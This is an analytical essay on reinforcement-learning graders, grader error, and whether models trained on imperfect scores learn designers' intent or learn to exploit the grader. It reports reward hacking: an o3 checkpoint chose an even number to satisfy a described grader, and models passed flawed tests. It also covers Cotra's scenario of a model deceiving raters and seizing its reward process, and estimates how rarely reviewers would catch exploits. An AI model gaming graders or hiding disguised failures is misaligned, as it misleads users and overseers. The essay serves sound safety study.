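# When Predicting What Evaluators Reward Is Mostly Predicting What They Want

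## Graders, their errors, and the two policies compared

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a process called the *grader* scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. AI companies use this training method to build language models that reason, write software and carry out long tasks. Papers on the subject also use the terms "verifier", "checker" or "reward model" for the grader, depending on how it works. The model's way of turning tasks into outputs is its *policy*.

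Designers build a grader to stand in for their own judgment because they can't read millions of outputs. A decent grader mostly gives high scores to work they would approve of. A model could therefore earn high scores by working out either what the designers want or what the grader will reward. The two policies are equivalent when the grader is right, so any difference between them must come from the grader's mistakes.

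### The training loop

The reasoning model R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented case. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the procedure. For each question the current model writes 16 separate answers, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The grader scores each one. An algorithm named group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then gives answer *i* an *advantage*:

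A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

where r_i is the answer's own score. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Further terms in the formula limit how far one step can move the model. A step covers 32 questions, so 512 answers, and the run behind the first version of the model took 10,400 steps. Over that run its accuracy on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

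Suppose 4 of the 16 answers score 1 and the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25, the four answers that scored 1 get an advantage of about +1.7, and the rest get about −0.6. If all 16 get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The formula's only information about the task is the grader's scores. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, concludes that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including what it accepts by mistake.

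Graders come in several kinds:

- An *answer checker* compares a final answer with an answer key. A student's "0.5" should match a key that has "1/2", though a checker that only compares characters will mark it wrong.
- *Unit tests* run a program on inputs with known outputs, for example a tax calculator on a handful of incomes.
- A *reward model* is a neural network that learns from comparisons, such as which of two replies to a customer is more helpful, and then gives new replies a number.
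- A *language-model judge* is a general model with instructions to grade, for example to decide whether a summary covers the main points of an article.
- A *person* can grade too, as when an editor marks a draft.

Guo and colleagues used answer checkers and tests to grade mathematics and code, and kept reward models out of that part of training because they had seen models learn to game reward models. To limit such gaming, they used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of R1's training.

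### When the grader is wrong

The *intended reward*, r*, is the score the designers would give if they judged the output correctly. The *grader error* is the difference between the grader's score and r*. When scores are either 0 or 1, a *false positive* is a bad output that the grader accepts, and a *false negative* is a good output that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that the grader accepts.

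Defining r* already involves a choice. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designers want valid reasoning as well as right answers, a correct answer reached through a faulty step is a false positive.

A task in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, shows how these errors arise. It calls for a function named `common` that returns the sorted, unique elements two lists share. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show a version written by ChatGPT that sorts the shared elements but then converts the result to a set in its return line. A Python set doesn't preserve order, so the conversion can undo the sorting, but the function still passes the original tests.

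It passes the tests because of how Python stores small sets. The standard implementation keeps a small set in eight slots and, barring collisions, places each small whole number according to its remainder when divided by eight. The tests use shared elements such as 2, 3 and 4, which come out in ascending order anyway. Liu and colleagues added a test in which both lists are [6, 8, 1]. Eight has a remainder of zero, so it goes in the first slot and the function incorrectly returns [8, 1, 6].

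A model being trained on this task with the original tests as the grader might write 16 programs, of which eight are correct, four lose the order in a way the tests miss, and four return the wrong elements.

| Program | Number | Score from tests | Advantage from tests | Intended reward | Advantage from intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 1 | +0.6 | 1 | +1.0 |
| Loses the order | 4 | 1 | +0.6 | 0 | −1.0 |
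| Wrong elements | 4 | 0 | −1.7 | 0 | −1.0 |

The order-losing programs get the same upward push as the correct ones, when they should get a downward one. If the model later stops returning wrong elements, all 16 programs pass and every advantage is zero, so learning on this task stops without correcting the flaw.

This error is *systematic*, meaning that it depends on a property of the task or the output, so someone who knew the tests could predict it. That property is the *trigger*, here the conversion to a set after sorting. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of training on imperfect test suites, describes the suites' false positives as persistent because the same wrong program passes every time. A *random* error depends only on whether the output is good. For example, a faulty test server that passed one bad program in ten, whatever the program, would make random errors.

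*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines the two kinds in much the same way and explains why the difference matters in training. The rate of random error stays constant because no change in the model's outputs can affect it, while the rate of systematic error can change as the model learns to trigger the error or avoid it. In the table, the tests accept four of the eight bad programs, a false-positive rate of 50%. Once the wrong-element programs are gone, the only bad programs left are the ones the tests accept, so the rate rises to 100% even though the tests haven't changed.

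A predictable error can still be harmless, because training reinforces only what the model actually produces. A systematic false positive is *exploitable* if the policy produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. *Exposure* measures this by multiplying how often the policy produces the trigger by how often the grader then accepts the output. In the table, it is 4/16 × 1, or 0.25. The same tests would also accept a program that looked up the expected outputs in a stored list, but a model that never writes such a program has zero exposure to that error.

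False negatives can also be systematic. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of repairs to real open-source software. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the task description, so many valid repairs fail before the tests check their behavior.

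### Two policies that mostly agree, and a third

An *evaluator-model policy* acts on its prediction of what the grader will reward, while an *intent-following policy* acts on its prediction of what the designers or users want. Suppose both have the same skill and information, and each chooses, from the outputs it can reach, the one it expects to do best by its own standard. If the grader's score equals the intended reward for all of those outputs, both policies rank them the same way and choose the same one, provided they also break ties the same way.

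*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, starts from this point. Both policies earn full marks wherever the grader rewards the intended behavior, so training penalizes neither there. Carlsmith (2023), in *Other models training might produce*, compares two engineers, one trying to build the widget the company wants and the other trying to get a good performance review. If the reviews track widget quality, the company gets the same widgets from both.

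The two policies can still agree when the grader is wrong. The tests for `common` give the order-losing program the same score as a correct one, so an evaluator-model policy neither gains nor loses points by writing the flawed version. Whether it does will depend on something else, such as the effort saved or a habit from earlier training. Random errors don't separate the policies either, as long as good outputs still score higher on average than bad ones, because producing a good output is still the best way to get a high score.

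The `get_annotation` task differs because its grader rewards using a specific function name that the designers never asked for. An intent-following policy writes a valid repair under whatever function name seems sensible, and will probably fail. An evaluator-model policy that could guess the name would use it and pass.

OpenAI gives a real case of such guessing from another task, where the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not explicitly call for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added this parameter around that version, and went on, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." Its reasoning plainly took the grader into account. But the project's maintainers had also chosen to add `edit_only`, so a model predicting what the maintainers wanted could have written the same code.

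A third possibility is that the model represents neither the grader nor anyone's intent. Højmark and colleagues recall a well-known experiment in which a game-playing agent earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Such a policy consists of *narrow habits* that happened to score well. A coding model might likewise learn to call `set` whenever a request contains "unique" and `sorted` whenever it contains "common elements". It would solve the HumanEval task perfectly, but it would still sort the common elements if asked for them in order of first appearance.

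That last request separates the habit from both other policies, even with a flawless grader. The intent-following and evaluator-model policies both keep the original order, the first because the user asked for it and the second because the tests will check it. So an unfamiliar task can expose a narrow habit, but distinguishing the other two policies requires a case where the grader errs or the model believes it does.

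Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, use "kludge" for a patchwork of context-dependent motives and rote patterns that together earn high reward. In their view, a good enough kludge fits the training process as well as reward-seeking does. The training method doesn't determine which one results because, as Carlsmith notes, reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded actions more likely but leaves open what goals, if any, the model acquires. Real models may well be mixtures that follow habits on familiar tasks, attend to the user in conversation, and attend to the grader on exercises that look like training.

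### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

*Reward hacking* means getting high scores through behavior the designers did not want. An observer who knows the task and the score can often recognize it without knowing the model's reasons. *Reward-seeking* means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Researchers can measure it by changing those beliefs and seeing how much the behavior changes.

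Neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by Højmark's team, gives the example of a model that always adds a "skip this test" marker to difficult tests. That is reward hacking, but it can be a reflex that training happened to reinforce, without the model thinking about reward. In an older example, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent with no notion of a grader learned to circle endlessly and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race.

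Conversely, a reward-seeker can behave impeccably. If its grader is accurate, or if it has found no errors worth exploiting, the best way to get a high score is to do the job well. Its motive shows only when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues report an example from a late checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of OpenAI's o3 model, taken before any safety training. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

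Counting a model's hacks doesn't show why it hacks, and the reason affects what it is likely to do next. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's essay, argues that a capable reward-seeker has an incentive to find new ways to get reward as they become available, while a model that hacks out of a collection of habits is unlikely to pursue strategies far from anything in its training.

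*Metagaming*, a third term easily confused with both, means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task as presented, such as wondering whether a simulated office is really a test. A model can metagame and then ignore the grader's preferences. It can also seek reward without metagaming if the task itself describes the grader.

The evidence therefore has to address three separate questions. The first is when the two policies act differently. If both understand the grader correctly, they differ only when the grader makes an error, but the `common` task shows that an error isn't enough. It also has to change which output a policy would choose. The second question is when training favors one policy, which depends on whether the model encounters such errors during training and how much they affect its score. The third is when an observer can tell which policy a model has. High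 scores can't show this, because both policies earn them, and a reward hack can't either, because it may be only a habit.

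## The argument that predicting reward is mostly predicting intent

The case for treating the two policies as nearly interchangeable is simple enough to write as an equation. For a given task and output,

score = r* + b + noise

where r* is the intended reward, b is the part of the grader's error that someone could predict from the task and the output, and the noise is whatever remains, which averages out to zero. A policy can't aim at noise. An evaluator-model policy therefore picks the output with the highest r* + b, while an intent-following policy picks the one with the highest r*. If b is small, predicting the score is mostly a matter of predicting r*.

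Most of the disagreement is about how small b has to be, and for which outputs.

### When an error changes the choice

Call the intent-following policy's choice x, and let y be some other output. The evaluator-model policy prefers y when r*(y) + b(y) is greater than r*(x) + b(x), which rearranges to

b(y) − b(x) > r*(x) − r*(y)

The left side is y's advantage in grader error, and the right side is its shortfall in intended reward. The policies choose differently only if some output they can produce has an advantage bigger than its shortfall. Suppose an essay grader adds 0.05 to the score of any long essay. Padding a short essay until it counts as long raises its score if the padding lowers the intended reward by 0.03, but not if it lowers it by 0.08.

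Some errors cancel in this condition. For example, a grader that takes 0.1 off every score changes no choices. Random errors also matter little. If a pass/fail grader accepts a random fraction α of bad outputs and rejects a random fraction β of good ones, then b is α for a bad output and −β for a good one. These errors give the bad output an advantage of α + β, but its shortfall is 1. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.02, the advantage is only 0.07.

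Whether an error is predictable also depends on the model. For example, some hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`. If a model has no information about the project, many sensible names look equally likely to it, so the error is effectively noise. But the same error is part of b for a model that can recall the project's later code. So b can grow as models learn more about the grader, even if the grader doesn't change.

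The inequality also limits how far an evaluator-model policy's output can fall short of what its designers want. Suppose b always lies between −e and +e, and let y now be the output that the evaluator-model policy chose. Since it chose y over x, the shortfall r*(x) − r*(y) is at most b(y) − b(x), which is at most 2e. In the worst case, the grader underrates the best output by e and overrates the chosen one by e. If an essay grader is never off by more than 0.05, a policy that maximizes only the grade writes essays within 0.1 of the best it could do.

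This bound is reassuring only if the limit e holds for every output the policy can reach, and a low average error doesn't guarantee that. With a pass/fail grader, a bad output that is sure to pass has b = 1, so the bound allows a loss of 2 when the largest possible loss is 1. The bound is therefore no help for unit tests and answer checkers on any task with a reliable loophole. The risk there depends on how many tasks have such a loophole and how often the policy finds it.

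### A worked example

If a policy truly solves 80% of its tasks, and the grader accepts 98% of good solutions and 5% of bad ones, the average score is 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.794.

Another policy has the same skill and a good model of the grader. In a tenth of the tasks it can't solve, which is 2% of all tasks, it finds a loophole that the grader is certain to accept. Its average score is 0.784 + 0.18 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.813. It acts differently in 2% of *episodes* (attempts at a task).

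Some gains from modeling the grader are harmless. Suppose the grader rejects 2% of good solutions only because of their format, like the checker that accepts "1/2" but rejects "0.5". A policy that learns the accepted format recovers all of those points and scores 0.810 without giving any worse answers. Most designers would welcome that gain, but it is nearly as large as the gain for the policy with loopholes, so you can't tell from a rising score which kind of knowledge the model has learned.

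| Policy | Average score | Tasks truly solved | What it does differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows intent | 0.794 | 80% | (baseline) |
| Formats correct answers to suit the checker | 0.810 | 80% | Presentation only |
| Uses loopholes on tasks it can't solve | 0.813 | 80% | Exploits in 2% of episodes |
| Uses loopholes wherever they exist | 0.815 | 72% | Exploits in 10% of episodes |

The last row assumes that a tenth of the solvable tasks also have loopholes. A loophole that is sure to work scores 1 and a correct solution scores 0.98 on average, so b favors the loophole by 1.02, slightly more than its shortfall of 1. A policy that maximizes only the score will take the loophole. Compared with the row above, this raises the average score by less than 0.002 and cuts the share of tasks truly solved by eight percentage points.

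Less reliable loopholes are useful to a policy mainly when it is unlikely to solve the task. If its own solution has probability p of being right, the grader will accept that solution with probability 0.05 + 0.93p. This is 98% for a solution that is certainly right, about 52% for one with an even chance of being right, and 5% for one that is certainly wrong. A loophole increases expected reward only if the grader accepts it more often than that, so exploits should cluster on the tasks that are hardest for the model.

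An observer could easily miss these exploits. In the third row, the chance that n randomly chosen episodes contain no exploit is 0.98^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 149. Someone who reads 50 episodes has a 36% chance of finding no exploit. These figures assume that the reader recognizes every exploit. A reader who recognizes half of them needs 299 episodes, and one who misses the same exploits as the grader will never find any. Comparing average scores is much less efficient, because an ordinary significance test would need nearly 7,000 episodes from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.794 and 0.813.

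The training algorithm can reinforce exploits without a person recognizing them. A step the size of DeepSeek's, with 512 answers, would contain about ten exploits on average.

### What "mostly" counts

The policies in the first and third rows agree in 98% of episodes, but the rate of agreement is a poor guide to harm. The policy in the second row might reformat every correct answer, and so behave differently in most episodes without making anything worse.

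Another measure is how much of the variation in scores the intended reward explains. For the intent-following policy in the example, it explains 85%, so whether an attempt passes depends mostly on whether the work is good. On tasks the policy can't solve, however, it explains none of the variation, because every attempt has an r* of zero and any difference in score comes from the grader's error. Predicting reward can therefore be mostly predicting intent over a whole training set, but not at all on its hardest tasks. This matters for methods like GRPO, which compare attempts at the same task. If one attempt in 16 passes by exploiting a loophole and the grader rejects the other 15, the exploit gets an advantage of +3.9 and each honest failure gets −0.26.

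Counting consequences can change the comparison again. The table gives an honest failure and a disguised one the same intended reward of zero, but their effects differ. A user will look for a replacement if a program visibly fails, but may put it into service if it only appears to work. If a disguised failure did 40 times as much harm as a correct solution does good, the 2% of exploits would cancel the benefit of the 80% of tasks solved. The designers could include that harm in r*, and the two policies would then have very different average r* despite agreeing in 98% of episodes.

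### Why rare disagreements might dominate

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, makes this kind of argument about future systems. The essay imagines a company, Magma, that uses human feedback on many kinds of tasks to train a model called Alex until it can do scientific research on its own. By then Alex understands the people who rate it, and those people make systematic mistakes. When they hold a false belief, repeating it scores better than correcting it. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by not saying that the Earth goes around the Sun. Raters may also notice a supply chain's daily efficiency more readily than its resilience to rare shortages, so a model can raise its score by sacrificing resilience.

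Cotra then compares straightforward honesty with "playing the training game," which means making behavior look as good as possible to the raters and disregarding their intent wherever it conflicts with reward. Honesty can at best earn as much reward, and only if training contains no situation in which Alex could realize that dishonesty would earn more. Magma could hire more thoughtful raters, test Alex in artificial situations and penalize any misbehavior it finds. Cotra expects such measures to make everyday behavior much better, but also to leave Alex looking for any remaining mistakes in how it is rewarded.

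The direct harm during training might be small. Cotra mentions white lies, answers that suit a rater's politics and extra effort on whatever is easiest to measure, and notes that students, employees and politicians do the same. The worry is what this strategy leads to once many copies of Alex are working in the outside world, faster than people can follow. Alex might then be able to get high reward by seizing control of the process that assigns it. In terms of the bound, e was small for everything Alex could do in the lab, but b is very large for this new option. Agreement in the lab, however close, gives no information about outputs Alex could not produce there.

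Cotra's conclusion depends on explicit assumptions: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training is enough to produce them, and the companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. Even on those assumptions, Cotra isn't confident that the conclusion is right.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a similar argument in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors." He argues that the best predictor of their ratings will therefore predict the errors too, and that a system that perfectly learned and maximized those ratings would kill the raters.

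This combines a claim about prediction with a claim about maximizing, and the two need different support. The claim about prediction is hard to dispute, because if an error follows a simple rule, a model that has learned the rule will predict scores better than one that hasn't. The claim about maximizing holds only if some output has a very large b, the system can find that output, and training has produced a system that maximizes ratings. Yudkowsky supports the first condition in item 18, where he points to outputs that deceive or replace the human operators and so produce a high reward. But in item 16 he denies that training on an exact objective makes a system go on pursuing that objective in new environments. Item 20 is therefore best read as the conditional claim that a system that did learn to maximize human ratings would be lethal, whether or not training is likely to produce one.

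*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects anonymous reactions to Yudkowsky's list from eight DeepMind safety researchers. One mostly agreed with item 20 but called it misleading, because a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model can't easily exploit the remaining systematic errors. Another agreed with the item as worded but was unsure whether people could build enough self-correction into the most important parts of human feedback. Both accept that systematic errors exist but leave open whether a model could exploit them.

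Zack M. Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir argues that raters will make mistakes, so training pushes a model toward modeling the training process instead of adopting the values its designers hoped for. Simplicia finds this philosophically plausible but can't reconcile it with *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), which found that image classifiers tolerate huge numbers of wrong labels. She asks why biased ratings wouldn't just make a model perform slightly worse.

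The 2e bound is a precise version of Simplicia's expectation that small errors lead to small losses. But the evidence about labels covers only part of the problem. Davis notes that the classifiers do well as long as the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. A systematic error can make the wrong answer the best-rewarded one for a whole class of inputs, and more data of the same kind will then reinforce the error.

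In the discussion below the dialogue, Davis describes a distinction that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew in 2015 between two systems for labeling videos. One predicts which label a person would give. The other connects descriptions to videos roughly as the person's own brain does. Suppose both are given a video of a message offering $100 to anyone who classifies it as an apple. The system that predicts the person may answer "apple," because a person might take the money. The system that has learned to recognize apples should not, because the video shows only text. According to Davis's summary, Christiano thought a search for simple programs would tend to find the predictor of people, while a search for small circuits would tend to find the recognizer of apples. Davis agrees that building the predictor without realizing it would be disastrous, but considers the likelihood of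 that an empirical question about how training generalizes.

### How strongly a small advantage pulls

An evaluator-model policy that scores 0.813 instead of 0.794 has an advantage, but training might not find or act on that advantage. Davis discusses a game-playing agent that learned to run right because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to teach the agent to go for the coin. In the dialogue, this is encouraging because it suggests that designers can correct a mistaken goal by changing few episodes. But it also suggests that episodes in which two goals favor different actions can have a disproportionate effect. A loophole in 2% of episodes might similarly teach a model to prefer the grader's verdict to the designers' intent.

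That comparison has limits. The agent already had to reach the coin to earn its reward, and a simple feature of the screen showed where the coin was. Finding a loophole, by contrast, may take a long chain of reasoning, and each task may have a different loophole.

In an online discussion of Cotra's essay, a skeptical reader described another way training could go. A model learns roughly what people want, because that earns reward from the start, and then adds specific tricks for cases where feedback is poor. Many human aims never conflict with reward during training, since raters don't knowingly reward a model for disempowering them or making them unhappy. By the time the model understands its training well enough to aim at reward directly, it already has reliable ways of earning nearly all of it, so there is little pressure to replace them.

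The reply was that the pressure never quite disappears, because in almost any complex task a model could do slightly better by thinking about the raters and not being completely candid. The skeptic found this persuasive but still wondered whether a model would learn each trick separately or work them out by reasoning about reward. The answer probably depends on how varied the grader's errors are. A few habits will capture most of the gain if the same loopholes keep recurring, but a general model of the grader is more useful if each task has its own.

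Carlsmith uses the term *reward-on-the-episode seeker* for a model that values doing well by the reward process for its own sake, within the episode scored in training. Carlsmith considers it a natural hypothesis that training produces such a model, because its goal leads to highly rewarded behavior. Designers can also detect and penalize many of the alternatives. For example, they can expose a curiosity-driven model by giving it a task where following its curiosity scores badly. An intent-following policy is harder to weed out this way, because it also earns full marks on any correctly graded test.

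The restriction to a single episode matters because a model that cares only about the current episode has less reason to attempt the long campaign in Cotra's story. Carlsmith thinks people move too quickly from a model that wants reward now to one that wants reward for all time, when training directly pushes only for wanting reward now. Carlsmith also notes that models might value different parts of the reward process, such as the rater's opinion or the number in a database. These coincide as long as nobody tampers with the process, but a model that could tamper would act quite differently depending on which it valued.

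Some alignment researchers conclude that designers should never set out to build an agent that aims at good evaluations. This objection concerns what the agent is trying to do, not the use of grades in training. For example, one student may want to write good history, while another wants the examiner to think the history is good. If both discover that the examiner never checks footnotes, the discovery is useful only to the second student, who can save a week of work. Making the examiner stricter doesn't remove that student's interest in finding what the examiner still misses.

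Intent-following policies also make mistakes. Such a policy has only an estimate of r*, so it picks the output with the highest r* + d, where d is its own misjudgment. The 2e argument applies to d just as it did to b, so an intent-following policy that searched through enough outputs would tend to settle on ones it had overrated. But if it discovers d, it has a reason to correct for it or to ask, whereas an evaluator-model policy that discovers b has a reason to use it.

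### Whether want and error can be told apart

This argument assumes that a judgment divides into a part the designers want and a part that is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a reason to doubt that anyone could separate the two by watching what people do.

They describe a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the planner p turns wants into behavior, including all the person's biases. An observer who can predict the behavior perfectly still knows only the combined result, p(R). Many pairs produce the same result:

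- The person wants nothing in particular and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite and always chooses the worst option.

Any R will fit if it is paired with a suitable planner. More observation can't distinguish between these pairs, because they make the same predictions about everything observable.

Scientists usually resolve such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and show that this doesn't help either. A short program can construct each of the three strange pairs from the behavior itself, so in any reasonable programming language they are among the simplest pairs that fit. Every sensible pair also has an inverted version, with the opposite wants and a planner that reverses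 them, and the program for it is about as long.

They also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the strange ones, because it has to specify exactly how strong each bias is. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for something. This effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and the sensible pair would have to include such details for every bias and situation.

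The same problem arises with a grader. Given its average scores, anyone can choose any r*, define b as the remainder, and satisfy the equation at the start of this section. Suppose an editor consistently gives lower marks to essays in the first person. That could be a considered preference about style or a prejudice the editor would disown, and the marks are the same in both cases. An evaluator-model policy can predict the marks without distinguishing the two, but an intent-following policy has to distinguish them, which it can't learn to do from the marks alone. Learning purely from scores therefore favors the evaluator-model policy, regardless of how well training searches for loopholes.

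Critics of Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the same reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics, which few people accept. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, and there too one can write down a degenerate pair, such as one whose "starting conditions" list everything that ever happens. The critics add that a sensible account of a person could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the person's behavior. This is a fair objection to the conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support mostly informally. It has less force against the inverted pair, which they prove is about as complex as the pair it inverts in any reasonable language.

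Armstrong's later essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* explains why the inverted pair matters. People attribute preferences to someone in order to satisfy them, rather than to predict behavior. Reversing both the preferences and the planner leaves every prediction unchanged but reverses what a helpful machine ought to do.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and when they are mistaken, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity, which the paper calls *normative assumptions*. Once designers supply a few of these, a machine may be able to infer the rest from data. For example, if designers assume that the grader is never off by more than e, then r* must lie within e of the average score, and the 2e bound applies even though the exact division remains unknown. Designers could also assume that what people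 write about their own mistakes is evidence of what they want. Language models are trained on a great deal of such writing, although Armstrong and Mindermann caution that people's judgments about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

How much the objection matters depends on the grader. With unit tests, the designers usually have a standard that is independent of the scores. The HumanEval task requires sorted elements, and we can tell that [8, 1, 6] isn't sorted without a theory of human preferences. The objection matters most when the grader is the person whose wishes are in question, or a reward model trained on such people's choices.

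Comparing two graders reveals some of their errors. If they share r* but have errors b₁ and b₂, the difference between their average scores is b₁ − b₂, which exposes every error that only one of them makes. An error they both make cancels out, so from their scores alone it looks like something the designers want.

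## Mathematical models of when grader errors matter

The 2e bound is useful only if designers can put an upper limit on grader error, and they rarely can. They may have a better idea of how errors are distributed, for example that most are small and a few are large. Some mathematical models use this distribution to predict what happens when a person or an algorithm keeps favoring high scores. Others describe which kinds of reasoning become stronger during training.

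### Picking the highest score

Suppose the intended rewards of a model's outputs follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and variance 9. The grader adds an error that is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is independent of the intended reward, so knowing how good an output is tells you nothing about how wrong its score is. For an output with score s,

expected intended reward = s × 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9s

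On average, 90% of a high score's excess over the mean comes from real quality and 10% from error, however high the score is. The best-scoring of 16 outputs has an expected score of 5.6, of which 5.0 is intended reward. Choosing directly by intended reward would give an expected 5.3. With 10,000 outputs, the expected score rises to 12.2, of which 11.0 is intended reward, so stronger selection adds some error but nine times as much real quality as error.

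The 90% also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. GRPO compares answers to the same question, and these may be much more alike than answers to different questions. If their intended rewards have a variance of only 0.5, a third of the excess in the same grader's scores comes from real quality (0.5/1.5).

### When the largest errors take over

This reassuring result depends on the shape of the error distribution. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Suppose we replace the normal error with a heavy-tailed one that has the same variance of 1 (a rescaled Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom):

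| Score | Expected intended reward, normal error | Expected intended reward, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 18.0 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 27.0 | 1.3 |

At a score of 10, the two graders look much the same. But a score of 20 from the heavy-tailed grader is mostly evidence of a large error, because an error near 20 is much more likely than an intended reward near 20, which would be almost seven standard deviations above the mean. About one output in 30,000 scores that high with this grader, so a training run that scores millions of outputs would include many of them.

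*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. It assumes that the error is independent of the intended reward and meets a condition slightly stricter than being heavy-tailed, and that the intended reward has a sufficiently lighter tail. Under these assumptions, if you keep only outputs that score above a threshold and keep raising it, the expected intended reward eventually falls back to its average across all outputs. If the error is instead independent with a light enough tail, and the intended reward has no upper limit, the expected intended reward grows without limit as the threshold rises.

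Companies often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model drifts from its starting version. They measure the drift by *KL divergence*, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's outputs. In their main result, Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed error, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence, while their average intended reward is no better than the starting model's.

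With the heavy-tailed error in the table, a policy can raise its average score with little divergence by very occasionally producing enormous errors. If it produces errors above 1,000 once in every 100 outputs, the average score rises by at least 10, at a divergence of about 0.17. If it instead produces errors above 100,000 once in every 10,000 outputs, the average score also rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.003. With the normal error, raising the average error by 10 requires a divergence of at least 50.

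The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence will more likely both grow large, in which case the intended reward might grow too.

They also checked two open reward models for heavy tails. One model's scores looked roughly normal on 30,000 sequences of random words and word fragments. The other, Starling 7B-alpha, gave ambiguous results on random text but looked light-tailed on 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. A search for text that Starling would overrate found nothing dangerous. Using the best result 1% of the time would raise a policy's average reward by about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the error is light-tailed.

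Independence is the more doubtful assumption. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online essay about the same result, explains that earlier work had already covered competing goals, and that the interesting finding was that selection could fail even without such a conflict. But real errors probably do depend on quality. In earlier experiments, training too hard against a reward model made outputs worse, which light-tailed, independent errors wouldn't explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the features a reward model overrates are often ones people dislike.

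Selection can also fail when the grader's errors are unbiased but depend on the intended reward. In one of their examples, intended reward is normal with variance 1. The grader adds an error of variance 4 to outputs whose intended reward is within one unit of the average, and scores all others exactly. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the outputs with errors, so selection can't raise the expected intended reward above 1.

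Pass/fail graders can't have heavy tails because their scores stop at 1. But they give every accepted output the same score, so the score can't separate good accepted outputs from bad ones. Suppose a grader accepts 98% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones. If 80% of a model's attempts are good, 99% of the accepted ones are good. If only 1% of its attempts are good, 17% of the accepted ones are good.

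### Why almost any imperfect reward can be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether a worse policy could ever get a higher score. They call two reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

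Such safe simplifications disappear once policies can mix actions in any proportion. Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable reward must then either rank all policies exactly as the intended reward does or give them all the same value. For example, suppose three outputs have intended rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the grader scores them 0, 0.6 and 1. The grader ranks the outputs correctly. But a policy that always writes the middle output has a grader score of 0.6 and an intended reward of 0.5, while one that writes the best output 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time averages 0.55 on both. The grader therefore ranks the first policy higher, even though the second has the higher intended reward.

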